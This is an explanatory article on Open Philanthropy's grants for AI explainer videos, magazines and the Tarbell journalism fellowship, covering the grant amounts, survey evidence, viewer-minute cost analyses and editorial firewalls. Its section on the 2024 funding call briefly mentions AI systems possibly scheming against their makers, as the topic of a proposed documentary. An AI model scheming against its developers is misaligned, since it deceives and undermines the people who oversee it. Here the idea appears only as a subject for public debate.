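# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI journalism, magazines and explainer videos, 2021 to 2025

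## Who Open Philanthropy was and why it paid for media

Open Philanthropy was a large American grantmaker that gave away money from a few very wealthy donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It worked on global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, among other causes. From late 2021 it also paid for media about AI and the long-term future, including YouTube explainers, a magazine and a fellowship that places reporters in newsrooms. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

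### The donors and the organisation

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures kept the money and paid most of the grants, while Open Philanthropy's staff looked for projects, investigated them and "recommended" them for payment. Almost every grant record uses that verb, which can make the staff's role seem more distant than it was. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation says it worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

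*Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) reports that the organization had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion by the time it was renamed. It began working in earnest with other donors only in 2024, when they supplied over $100 million, and that figure more than doubled in 2025. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were therefore, for most purposes, a single funder when the media grants of 2021 to 2023 were made.

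Coefficient Giving says it changed its name from Open Philanthropy mainly because of the growth in outside donors. It adds that people confused it with better-known organisations, and that "open" no longer fitted because, as it grew, it stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), an article for the news site Semafor, Max Tani mentions the renaming alongside the hiring of experienced political communications staff and the organisation's unhappiness with critical stories in Politico, but does not show that any of these led to another.

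Open Philanthropy divided its work into Global Health and Wellbeing, which covered subjects such as malaria, scientific research, housing policy and farm animals, and Global Catastrophic Risks, which covered pandemics, forecasting and AI. The staff chose causes based on how many individuals a problem affected and how deeply, how little money others already gave to it, and what additional money could achieve. AI scored well because the staff thought it might do enormous harm and few philanthropists were paying attention to it. Naina Bajekal, the organisation's director of communications, told Tani that AI could speed up science and economic growth but might also bring unprecedented risks.

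Much of the thinking in the catastrophic-risk half came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists also believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists give great weight to anything that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, because the loss would extend to every generation that might have followed. Few people worked on these dangers, and Open Philanthropy called grants meant to increase the number and ability of such people "capacity building".

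### Why the media money came from a recruiting team

Several teams in the catastrophic-risk half dealt with AI. The dedicated AI teams funded direct work, such as technical research on making AI systems safe and studies of how governments should regulate them. Most of the media grants came from a different team, led by Claire Zabel. In early 2022 it was called "Longtermist EA Movement-Building". It was later renamed "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Community Growth* page lists as a former name, and then "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

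Zabel (2022) explained in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the team tried to increase the number of people who could make progress on AI and pandemics, rather than work on those problems directly. It did so because, in Zabel's experience, a shortage of suitable people held back most projects in the field. The team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had already passed $65 million early in 2022. Zabel had come to regard committed people's time as scarcer than money, and was willing to spend more money to save it.

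Media was attractive under those conditions. Good original writing takes a deep understanding of the ideas, which was in short supply, but Zabel noted that spreading existing work depends more on money and marketing skill. Zabel listed books, web content and YouTube videos among the projects on which the team might spend tens of millions of dollars more. In the same post, Zabel feared that grantmakers would drift towards whatever came with impressive numbers, such as sponsorship of very popular content. They might then do less of the slower work with a few exceptionally promising people, which the team thought slightly more valuable when it reflected carefully.

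Several of the media projects reached the team through an open call. In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (July 2021), Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel invited applications from people interested in "growing the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future". They explained in a footnote that they wanted a larger pool of talent for longtermist work. Half of the call was for camps, scholarships and workshops for gifted people aged 15 to 25, and the other half for projects that would bring careful content on effective altruism, longtermism and catastrophic risk to large audiences through podcasts, YouTube channels, online courses, magazines or books, including fiction.

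Bergal and Zabel's hypothetical examples were close to what the team later funded. One was a set of collaborations with well-known YouTube creators, which would let a funder choose creators whose viewers resemble the people who tend to take up these ideas. Another was a magazine about technologies that might transform civilisation for better or worse. They cited as existing models the podcast of 80,000 Hours (a charity that gives career advice), Robert Miles's YouTube channel on AI alignment, and Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. They also thought that careless or misleading content could alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. Bergal told a commenter that the programme had no maximum budget and would probably run short of promising applications before money.

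A year later, *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (Eli Rose, 2022) reported 94 applications, of which about 24 had no apparent connection with effective altruism or longtermism. The team funded 25 of the other 70, rejected 28 and passed 15 to other funds. It gave out more than $5 million in all. The magazine Asterisk, animated videos by Should We Studio and a series of French videos on longtermism by Gaëtan Selle all got their start this way. The contract with Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel and design studio, came from the same team, with Zabel as the investigator.

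### The survey evidence

Bergal and Zabel had two reasons to think that content would bring people in. The first was that many of the longtermists they talked to said a particular piece of writing or a video had been central to their change of direction. The second was a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, which Rose (2021) wrote up in detail in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*.

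For the survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who were doing or might do longtermist work and whose careers looked especially valuable. It invited 242 of them, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. Rose reported in another post of the series that 61% of the respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

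In one part of the questionnaire, respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, works and meeting places connected with effective altruism had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. Organisations received 60 to 70% of the total credit, content such as books and blog posts 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20%. When Rose added direct contact with particular people, using a question about each respondent's few largest influences, the share for content fell to about 15%. The works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky scored as well as whole organisations. Bergal and Zabel emphasised this in their call, noting that on one measure Bostrom's writing alone had 68% of the impact of the top organisation.

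These shares divide the credit among items that Open Philanthropy had chosen to list. When respondents could name any four factors in their lives, only about 38% of their answers were specific people, organisations, works or groups, and many of the others were general, such as a supportive family. Some measures also gave more weight to the answers of people whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers expected to be more valuable.

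The survey was also a weak guide to the media that the team went on to fund. Its headline shares do not separate video from books and essays, and the writers who stood out had become influential through long, demanding texts. Bergal and Zabel suggested that distributing such proven works more widely might achieve more for the same effort than creating new content. Only about 2% of respondents had first heard of these ideas from a podcast. Yet in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey of the movement, podcasts were the first contact for 15.2% of those who joined in 2020. Timing probably explains the gap. Most of the influences in Open Philanthropy's survey date from 2015 to 2018, because people usually took some years to come to its advisers' notice.

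A follow-up survey in 2023 drew 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. Respondents named, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, and Bergal (2026) published the answers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%). Eleven per cent named Yudkowsky's writing, and 4 or 5% named each of four other authors (William MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom and Toby Ord).

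Bergal's table includes influences named by as few as five people, but no video channel or magazine appears in it. This is only weak evidence against the media grants, because the first of them were little more than a year old at the time. Bergal also remarks that content, unlike events and training programmes, needs to be of exceptionally high quality to have a sizable effect, which makes it riskier to fund at scale.

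Both surveys covered only people who had already joined the field or seemed likely to, a limit that a larger sample would not fix. Rose called the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories" and expected them to reveal little about people the same material had put off. The surveys also cannot show how many people read Bostrom and did not change course, or how many recruits would have entered the field without reading him. Respondents were also answering a funder that could see their names and that paid for many of the organisations on its list. Neither survey measured what a general audience learns from a video or a news story.

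### From recruiting towards informing

That last gap matters because the media grants were meant both to recruit people and to inform the public, and the two purposes call for different measures of success. A funder looking for recruits can count a video as a success if a few hundred able viewers change careers, whatever the other viewers thought of it. To judge whether the video informed the public, the funder has to consider what an ordinary viewer believes after watching it and whether the account was fair.

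The early grant texts are almost entirely about recruitment. Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio* page, for a grant of January 2022, describes animated videos that "will introduce viewers to effective altruism and related concepts", and repeats the aim of the 2021 call. The *Kurzgesagt* page, for a contract of March 2022, refers to topics relevant to effective altruism and to humanity's long-run future. From the start, Bergal and Zabel also had the wider hope of making these ideas "routine parts of conversation in intellectual spaces", but they expected that spreading the ideas would bring in recruits.

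The vocabulary began to change during 2023, though unevenly. When Should We Studio received more money that October, Good Ventures' *Should We Studio* record described the purpose of the same open call as growing the community of people "motivated to work on global catastrophic risk reduction". It no longer mentioned the long-term future in that sentence. A later version of the call on Open Philanthropy's website mentioned both, with catastrophic risk first. A new Kurzgesagt contract in May 2023 still referred to effective altruism and the long-run future, in the wording Open Philanthropy had used the year before.

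The September 2023 grant for the Tarbell Fellowship, the newsroom programme, supported a different kind of recipient. Open Philanthropy described the participants as early-career journalists interested in covering emerging technologies, especially AI, and did not mention introducing them to effective altruism. It still categorised the grant as growing the community of people focused on catastrophic risk. AI reporters do not fit easily in that category, because their job is to inform readers, whatever community they themselves belong to.

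The funder stated the second purpose explicitly in August 2024, when it replaced the 2021 call with Rose and Bergal (2024), *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. "Transformative" here means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. The new call was still meant to bring talent into the field and support people already in it, but it added a third aim, to contribute to "the discourse about transformative AI and its possible effects, positive and negative". Rose and Bergal now described capacity building as increasing society's ability to navigate the risks. They asked for media that informs and offers thoughtful, evidence-based discussion, such as a documentary series presenting the cases for and against the possibility of AI systems scheming against their makers.

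By 2025 Open Philanthropy was also paying for journalism outside the catastrophic-risk half of its work. Its November newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2025) announced an investment in The Argument, a new magazine, "to support journalism on policies related to abundance, progress, and economic growth", a description that does not mention recruitment.

The capacity-building team kept the older purpose. In March 2026, Bergal described its remit as increasing the number of talented people who aim to prevent global catastrophes. By then the team had 11 staff, who made up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. It had given away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal listed Tarbell among its biggest grantees, along with research training programmes and university groups.

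## Grants for Asterisk, Kurzgesagt and other explainers, and what they reached

From late 2021, Open Philanthropy committed nearly $16 million to magazines and video makers that covered AI, effective altruism or the long-run future. About four-fifths of it went to video, and Kurzgesagt alone received nearly half. The writers who stood out in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, though, had become influential through long texts.

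### The payments

The table is based on the grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Asterisk, Latecomer and The Argument are magazines, and the other recipients make videos.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Type of agreement | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Rational Animations | $285,000 | Two grants | Animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology |
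| Dec 2021 | Kurzgesagt | €2,413,800 | Contract, two years | Videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| Jan 2022 | Asterisk | $730,000 | Grant | Launch of a quarterly journal |
| Jan 2022 | Should We Studio | $2,320,000 | Grant, two years | Animated videos introducing effective altruism |
| 2021–22 | Gaëtan Selle | $50,000 | Contract | Videos in French about longtermism |
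| Mar 2022 | Kurzgesagt | €2,658,344 | Contract | Short videos for platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts |
| Apr 2023 | Asterisk | $937,231 | Grant | Support for the journal |
| May 2023 | Kurzgesagt | €1,600,000 | Contract | Videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future |
| May 2023 | Rational Animations | $1,000,000 | Grant | As in 2021 |
| Oct 2023 | Should We Studio | $245,000 | Exit grant | As in 2022 |
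| Feb 2024 | Rational Animations | €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355) | Grant, two years | As in 2021 |
| May 2024 | Asterisk | $1,134,769 | Grant | Support for the journal |
| – | Latecomer Institute | $234,000 | Grant | Launch of an online magazine about humanity's long-term interests |
| 2025 | The Argument | $1,000,000 | Investment | Journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth |

Kurzgesagt's three contracts total €6,672,144. The total is in euros because Open Philanthropy published two dollar conversions of the first contract, $2,649,936 in one version of its page *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* and $2,855,224 in another. Asterisk's grants total $2,802,000, and those to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, total about $2.78 million. Open Philanthropy at first listed the channel's 2024 grant as €2,740,000, but Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation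 Costs (2024)* lists exactly half that amount, €1,370,000. The table uses the lower figure.

Open Philanthropy named AI in the stated purpose of its funding only for Rational Animations. The other stated purposes referred to "effective altruism" or "the long-run future", and AI risk was at most one of the subjects these could cover. The $16 million is therefore an upper limit on what Open Philanthropy spent on explaining AI through these projects.

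That total leaves out the magazine The Argument, a borderline case. Its stated subject fits the aims of a separate Open Philanthropy programme, which *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) described as a way to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. The Argument is relevant to AI coverage mainly because critics later pointed to its headlines about AI.

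### Grants and contracts

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy gave money to "incubate and launch" the magazine Asterisk through the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Clara Collier became the magazine's editor, and the first issue came out that November. Asterisk covers a broad range of subjects, but it devoted its third issue, in mid-2023, to AI.

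*Asterisk* owed its start to Open Philanthropy, and each renewal grant was larger than the last. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk*, the page for the 2024 grant, describes a journal on "topics related to effective altruism, among others" and does not require a set number of articles on any of them. The grants left editors free to print what they thought worthwhile, though an editor who needs another grant has a reason to keep the funder's interests in mind.

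Kurzgesagt's first contractor agreement covered new videos on agreed subjects and translations of old ones. The second paid for short vertical videos, only "some" of which would deal with effective altruism or the long-run future, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. Much of the money may therefore have paid for ordinary science videos in new formats and languages, which could still help the funder by enlarging the channel's audience.

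The contract thus gave Open Philanthropy a say in subject and format that its grants to Asterisk did not. Kurzgesagt, a private company in Munich, was used to this arrangement, since its income in its early years came mainly from agency work. On its page for sponsors, *Let's create together!*, the studio still offers its videos to organisations that want to "raise awareness for a certain topic", and credits those that cover a video's production costs. The same page mentions a 2025 Gates Foundation grant towards the studio's general mission of making free, independently produced videos. That grant is much closer to the support that Asterisk received.

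Contracts are also harder for outsiders to trace. Open Philanthropy notes on its pages for Kurzgesagt and Selle that it does not usually publish contractor agreements, so its database may be missing other contracts with video makers.

### The criticism of Kurzgesagt

Kurzgesagt published *The Last Human – A Glimpse Into The Far Future* on 28 June 2022, and the video's description calls it a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The film considers what humanity could become if it survives, and argues that people who expect the end of the world neglect their descendants. On its website, in *The Last Human on Earth*, the studio attributes the sponsorship to an interest in humanity's distant future that it shares with Open Philanthropy. Many effective altruists were delighted with the film, though one objected that it dwelt on hypothetical future people and distracted from present suffering.

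In December 2022 another YouTube channel, The Hated One, accused Kurzgesagt of spreading propaganda for billionaires. It estimated that the studio had taken $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice what Kurzgesagt's supporters had given in total through the crowdfunding site Patreon. Much of that money came from Open Philanthropy, and an older part came from the Gates Foundation.

Kurzgesagt answered in January 2023 that viewers had supplied 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and that sponsorships and grants made up 24%. In March it released a video with a longer account, *How We Make Money on YouTube with 20M Subs*. According to Video Highlight's summary of the video, the shop had brought in 40% of revenue over eight years, advertising 13%, Patreon 9%, Open Philanthropy 5% and Gates organisations 3%. The studio also said that sponsors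 may suggest a broad topic such as global health, but that every contract bars them from influencing details or conclusions, and that Kurzgesagt has the final decision.

The 5% figure understates Open Philanthropy's share of the studio's revenue at the time. It covers eight years, but the first contract dates from December 2021, so all of the money arrived near the end of that period. Five per cent of eight years' revenue equals 40% of an average year's. The studio was probably earning more than its average by then, so the real share was probably below 40%, but it must still have been well above 5%. The critic's figure seems to overstate the share by counting the full value of contracts that the studio had not yet completed.

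The rules, if Kurzgesagt follows them, answer the charge that sponsors dictate what its videos conclude. The critic's evidence was mostly about the size of payments and the similarity between the videos' outlook and the donors'. But a sponsor can still get its views across without editing the script. A funder that believes the far future matters enormously can pay a studio that already agrees to make a film about it. Kurzgesagt writes that it loves to work with "like-minded people" and lists long-term thinking among the things it wants to inspire. It might have made *The Last Human* without a sponsor, but the contract made that film and others like it easier to afford.

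### How many people watched, and what that is worth

*The Last Human* had about 12.4 million views by May 2024, far more than the funder could have expected from a new channel. At 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to an article on longtermism by 80,000 Hours, or about 0.07% of views. Three thousand readers of a serious article is a respectable result for a recruiting team, but the low click rate means that nearly all viewers learned only what was in the film.

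No comparable figures are public for most of the other projects. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, September 2025), written outside Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to assess video makers. It compares about ten channels and podcasts, including only one recipient from the table above, Rational Animations. Austin Chen helps run Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, and Marcus Abramovitch distributes money through it. In the introduction to the cross-post in Manifund's newsletter, Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might support more of them.

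Their unit is the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute", which they calculate as follows:

**views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

The first three terms give the minutes that people spent watching. Where a creator did not supply real data, Abramovitch generally assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The other terms are weights:

- Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 stands for a person picked at random from the whole world and a more influential or talented viewer counts for more.
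- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a minute conveys something important. An average minute by Robert Miles, the long-established AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1.
- Qm runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear.

Abramovitch then divided by cost, counting the creators' unpaid time as an expense and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors.

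In Miles's row, for example, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. The cost assumed ten years of work at $100,000 a year. Multiplying by the combined weight of 12, which was due almost entirely to the audience, gives about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes if spent on promoting existing YouTube videos, or 10 if spent on paying someone on the average global income to watch.

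Miles replied in the comments on the analysis that outside funding was only about $300,000 and that the channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes. Adding his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, raised the total to 143.7 million minutes. With the weight still at 12, correcting only the channel's watch time gives 557 adjusted minutes per dollar. Also using the lower cost gives about 1,860, and including Computerphile gives about 5,750, fifteen times the original estimate.

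The largest of these figures is probably too high. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which the $300,000 leaves out. Computerphile presumably had its own production costs too. But even before considering quality, the figures vary widely depending on what counts as a cost and which videos are counted as part of a channel.

Other video makers did dispute the quality weights. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and TikTok clips about AI safety, found that Abramovitch had understated the clips' watch time by a factor of ten. He also proposed raising the combined weight for his long interviews from 0.2 to 2.7. One of the most watched interviews was with Miles, whose own channel had a weight sixty times higher. Abramovitch defended the clips' low weights, arguing that short excerpts convey a message poorly and that TikTok viewers are a less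 valuable audience, and invited readers to enter their own weights.

The host of the podcast Doom Debates wanted credit for the young show's potential growth. Abramovitch refused to count growth because every creator would predict it. 80,000 Hours' channel, AI in Context, scored well because of a single successful video, and Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned that the next one would probably do worse.

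Rational Animations ranked eighth, with or without the weights. It told Abramovitch that it had received $4,395,132 in grants. Open Philanthropy's $2.78 million would be about 63% of that. Abramovitch noted that the channel had spent more than all the others combined. It ranked low because animation is expensive; by Trazzi's account, it had the most views of any channel on the list. The ranking also compares average costs over a channel's life, so it does not measure what a funder's next dollar would achieve, and a well-made explainer may keep attracting viewers for years after the money is spent.

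The audience weight rests on particularly weak evidence. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Four worked in AI safety, and the rest were mostly people who happened to be at Mox, a San Francisco venue connected with Manifund, or at a social event, Taco Tuesday. They all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is good evidence that Miles reaches potential recruits, but it does little to justify valuing a minute of a Miles viewer's time three times as highly as a minute from a viewer of Rational Animations, which had an audience weight of 4.

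A different problem is that the weight for the message depends on which message the evaluator prefers. In Abramovitch's example, someone whose preferred message is "change your career to an AI safety career" would give that message a 1, a call to pause AI 0.5 and a call to accelerate it −1. A careful video that left viewers undecided could score lower than a one-sided video that the evaluator agreed with. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to persuade or recruit. But the media grants were also meant to inform the public, and for that purpose the formula could reward the wrong videos, because it leaves out accuracy and fairness unless the evaluator includes them in the weights.

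Even the unweighted minutes are a doubtful measure of influence. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters much less than the first, in which case the formula favours long videos. When Dickens calculated views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips moved to first place with 217, and Rational Animations had 5. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute clip. Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, agreed and pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times as much for a view of a long video as for a short one. Advertising prices are some evidence of what viewers do after watching, but mostly of what they buy.

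Abramovitch did not think the analysis should change funding much. Mox nevertheless used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to advertise a fellowship for twenty new video makers, calling it "two hours of attention per dollar we spend". Viewer-minutes measure the time people give up as well as a video's success in holding their attention, and someone can watch to the end without understanding or believing any of the video. One commenter compared the measure to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

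Finding out whether viewers changed their minds would require asking what they believed before and after watching, and preferably comparing them with people who had not watched. In the same discussion, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, described surveys of this kind. On average, 22% of respondents changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of the group's media items, and the change lasted. The group multiplied such rates by its estimated readership to calculate that it had changed the minds of 1.8 million people. That figure is much less reliable, because it relied mostly on newspaper circulation and the founder thought the readership estimates might be too high.

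Trazzi preferred to count the actions viewers took. The small channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to write to their representatives about AI, which led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, the campaign group whose emailing tool Siliconversations had used, that got about 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to the request, which took up the whole Siliconversations video, but thought the larger audience might still later do useful things that would be hard to measure.

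## How the Tarbell Fellowship pays and places reporters

In the Tarbell Fellowship, Open Philanthropy pays a nonprofit, which pays a reporter's salary. The reporter covers AI for a news outlet whose editors work for neither organization. By contrast, Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations directly for videos they made themselves.

### From training project to independent charity

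Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022, after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. Tarbell began as a project of Training for Good, which Crosson had co-founded, and later became an independent American charity, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

In a September 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center argued that newsrooms would neglect AI without outside help. It said that most outlets cannot afford long investigations and that short-staffed editors tend to follow product launches and funding deals. It added that many journalists doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or endanger society, largely because few of them have studied the evidence. Tarbell wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who deeply understand AI's large-scale risks. Its main funder shared its view that journalists should take those risks seriously.

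Open Philanthropy made its first grant, to Training for Good, in September 2023. It originally listed the grant at $575,000, but Good Ventures' *Training for Good* gives $999,000, after an update in February 2025. Part of the grant covered Training for Good's general running costs. Open Philanthropy added $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025, for a total of $4,703,000 across the three grants. It filed the 2024 grant under risks from AI and the other two under capacity building, though the headings may only reflect which team handled each grant.

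Other donors gave about $2.9 million between 2022 and 2026, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.11 million of that through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects, gave $593,334, and the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce AI risk, gave $150,000.

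The three Open Philanthropy grants make up about 62% of those sums. Manifund puts the share at 89% because it credits Coefficient Giving with $23.1 million in five grants. The three grants above account for only $4.7 million of that, so the higher share remains unconfirmed. Both calculations omit seven donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Tarbell identifies Open Philanthropy as its largest donor.

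Tarbell's appeals to the public did little to reduce this dependence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $200,000 in donations, but *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the charity's page on the donation site Every.org, shows $42,428 raised towards a goal of $400,000. A parallel appeal on Manifund raised $28,650. Tarbell returned all of it in September 2026 to protest Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

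### Selection, training and placement

According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, the 2027–28 fellowship takes about twenty months from the opening of applications to the last day in a newsroom. Applications opened on 28 September 2026 and closed on 22 November. Candidates take a work test in December and January. Tarbell interviews candidates in January and February, newsrooms interview them in February and March, and selection ends in late March.

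A newsroom therefore has a say in which reporter it takes, but only after Tarbell has tested and interviewed the candidates. On its website, Tarbell promises to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". However, when it advertised the 2025 placements on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site for the movement, it wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also recommended journalism to people interested in reducing those risks, saying they had neglected it as a career.

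The Tarbell Center dropped that recommendation from the next year's notice and said it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which a sceptic could also do. Tarbell wrote both notices for effective altruists, and neither shows how it scored applicants. But in the 2025 notice it asked for a particular attitude to AI as well as knowledge of it, which is hard to reconcile with the promise on the website. This could produce a selection effect, where a funder has influence through its choice of whom to fund, without giving any instructions about content.

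The training is a full-time remote course on AI and journalism that runs from 7 June to 6 August 2027, with guest lectures and graded assignments. A week-long summit follows in August, with speakers, workshops and networking, and Tarbell pays for travel and accommodation. Because Tarbell designs the curriculum, it can influence how fellows think about AI more directly during the course than after they join a newsroom.

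Fellows work full-time as reporters at their host outlets from September to May and may be able to stay for another year. The 2025 hosts included *Time*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *MIT Technology Review* and specialist publications such as ChinaTalk. By September 2026 Tarbell had partner newsrooms in Hong Kong, London and five American cities. It rarely sponsors visas, so most fellows need the right to work where the newsroom is.

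Tarbell pays each fellow's salary, and the host newsroom edits the fellow's work. Even the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article from 2025, notes that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as the host's other pieces. It also points out that the arrangement is valuable to newsrooms in financial trouble, such as NBC News, which took on a fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Such a newsroom might well choose a free AI reporter over a reporter on another subject whose salary it would have to pay. The fellowship can therefore increase AI coverage without anyone at Tarbell suggesting a story.

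### Pay and numbers

Tarbell offered up to $50,000 for the 2024 and 2025 placements. The maximum had risen to $70,000 by its September 2025 appeal. The fellowship advertised in late 2026 pays $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the local cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, receive $115,000 to $135,000.

The increase is smaller than it looks because the $50,000 covered a nine-month placement, or about $67,000 a year. If the new salaries are annual rates, the lowest is about an eighth above the old annualized maximum and the highest is about double it. Better pay may still change who applies. Someone with a secure newspaper job had little reason to leave it for $50,000 unless they cared a great deal about the subject, and higher salaries could attract good reporters with no prior commitment to AI safety.

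The fellowship had seven fellows in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. For 2026, Tarbell planned for twenty, including five senior fellows, and hoped to place people at outlets such as the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*. While still part of Training for Good, the Tarbell Center aimed to support 1,000 high-quality stories on AI by 2029. By September 2025, its target was 10,000 by 2030. Marcus Abramovitch, who had assessed the AI safety video makers, gave Tarbell $7,500 but worried that it wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he had done few calculations.

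Tarbell reported in the same appeal that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others freelanced, stayed at their hosts on Tarbell-funded extensions, or left journalism. The 2025 class had only just started work, so the 42% is probably a handful of people, some of whom might have found such jobs anyway. In a review that Manifund reproduces, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether people who want to cover AI need fellowships, given how much technology reporting already exists, but he thought a small amount of money per person could help them get started.

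### Reporting grants and residencies

Tarbell also pays for individual pieces of journalism. In 2025 it offered $1,000 to $15,000 per project and planned to distribute $350,000 in all. By June 2026 the maximum was $20,000 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply, and the money can cover any reporting cost, including their own time.

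For that round Tarbell wanted stories on leading AI companies, AI policy, government and military uses of AI, labour and China, as well as explainers. Earlier grants had supported a *MIT Technology Review* project on AI's energy use and an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain. These subjects go well beyond the catastrophic risks that concern Open Philanthropy most. But the grants give Tarbell more influence over what reporters cover than the fellowship does, because Tarbell chooses among proposals on topics it has listed, whereas fellows, once selected, get their assignments from an editor.

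The residencies give senior writers time to study AI or report on it in depth. Tarbell had supported three writers by September 2025. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at the technology publication Rest of World, was covering Chinese AI. Nathaniel Popper, a former *New York Times* technology correspondent, spent six months on research before joining Bloomberg as an editor. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, stayed at Tarbell to build up its newsletter, Transformer.

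### The safeguards, and why Transformer is different

An editorial firewall is a rule that those who give the money have no say in which stories are done or how. Tarbell has two, as Crosson described them to Semafor: one between donors and Tarbell, and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Its stated safeguards are as follows:

- Neither Tarbell nor its donors exert editorial control over what fellows produce.
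- Fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell.
- Tarbell does not accept anonymous donations greater than $10,000, and it discloses the donors who give more than that.
- Tarbell asks partner newsrooms to disclose the financial support they receive.

Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose the funding, but readers learn who paid for a story only if the newsroom agrees. NBC News disclosed the connection in one story that involved the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell's list of donors gives amounts only in wide bands. It puts both the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund between $100,000 and $1 million, so one could have given up to ten times as much as the other.

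The firewalls also leave Tarbell free to choose subjects and people. In *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist, Tarbell acknowledges that some programmes have "priority focus areas" and promises to select on merit within them. Any funder with limited money has to make such choices. A newsroom can still reject a fellow's pitch, rewrite the article or assign something else, and it has its own reputation to protect if the reporting is slanted.

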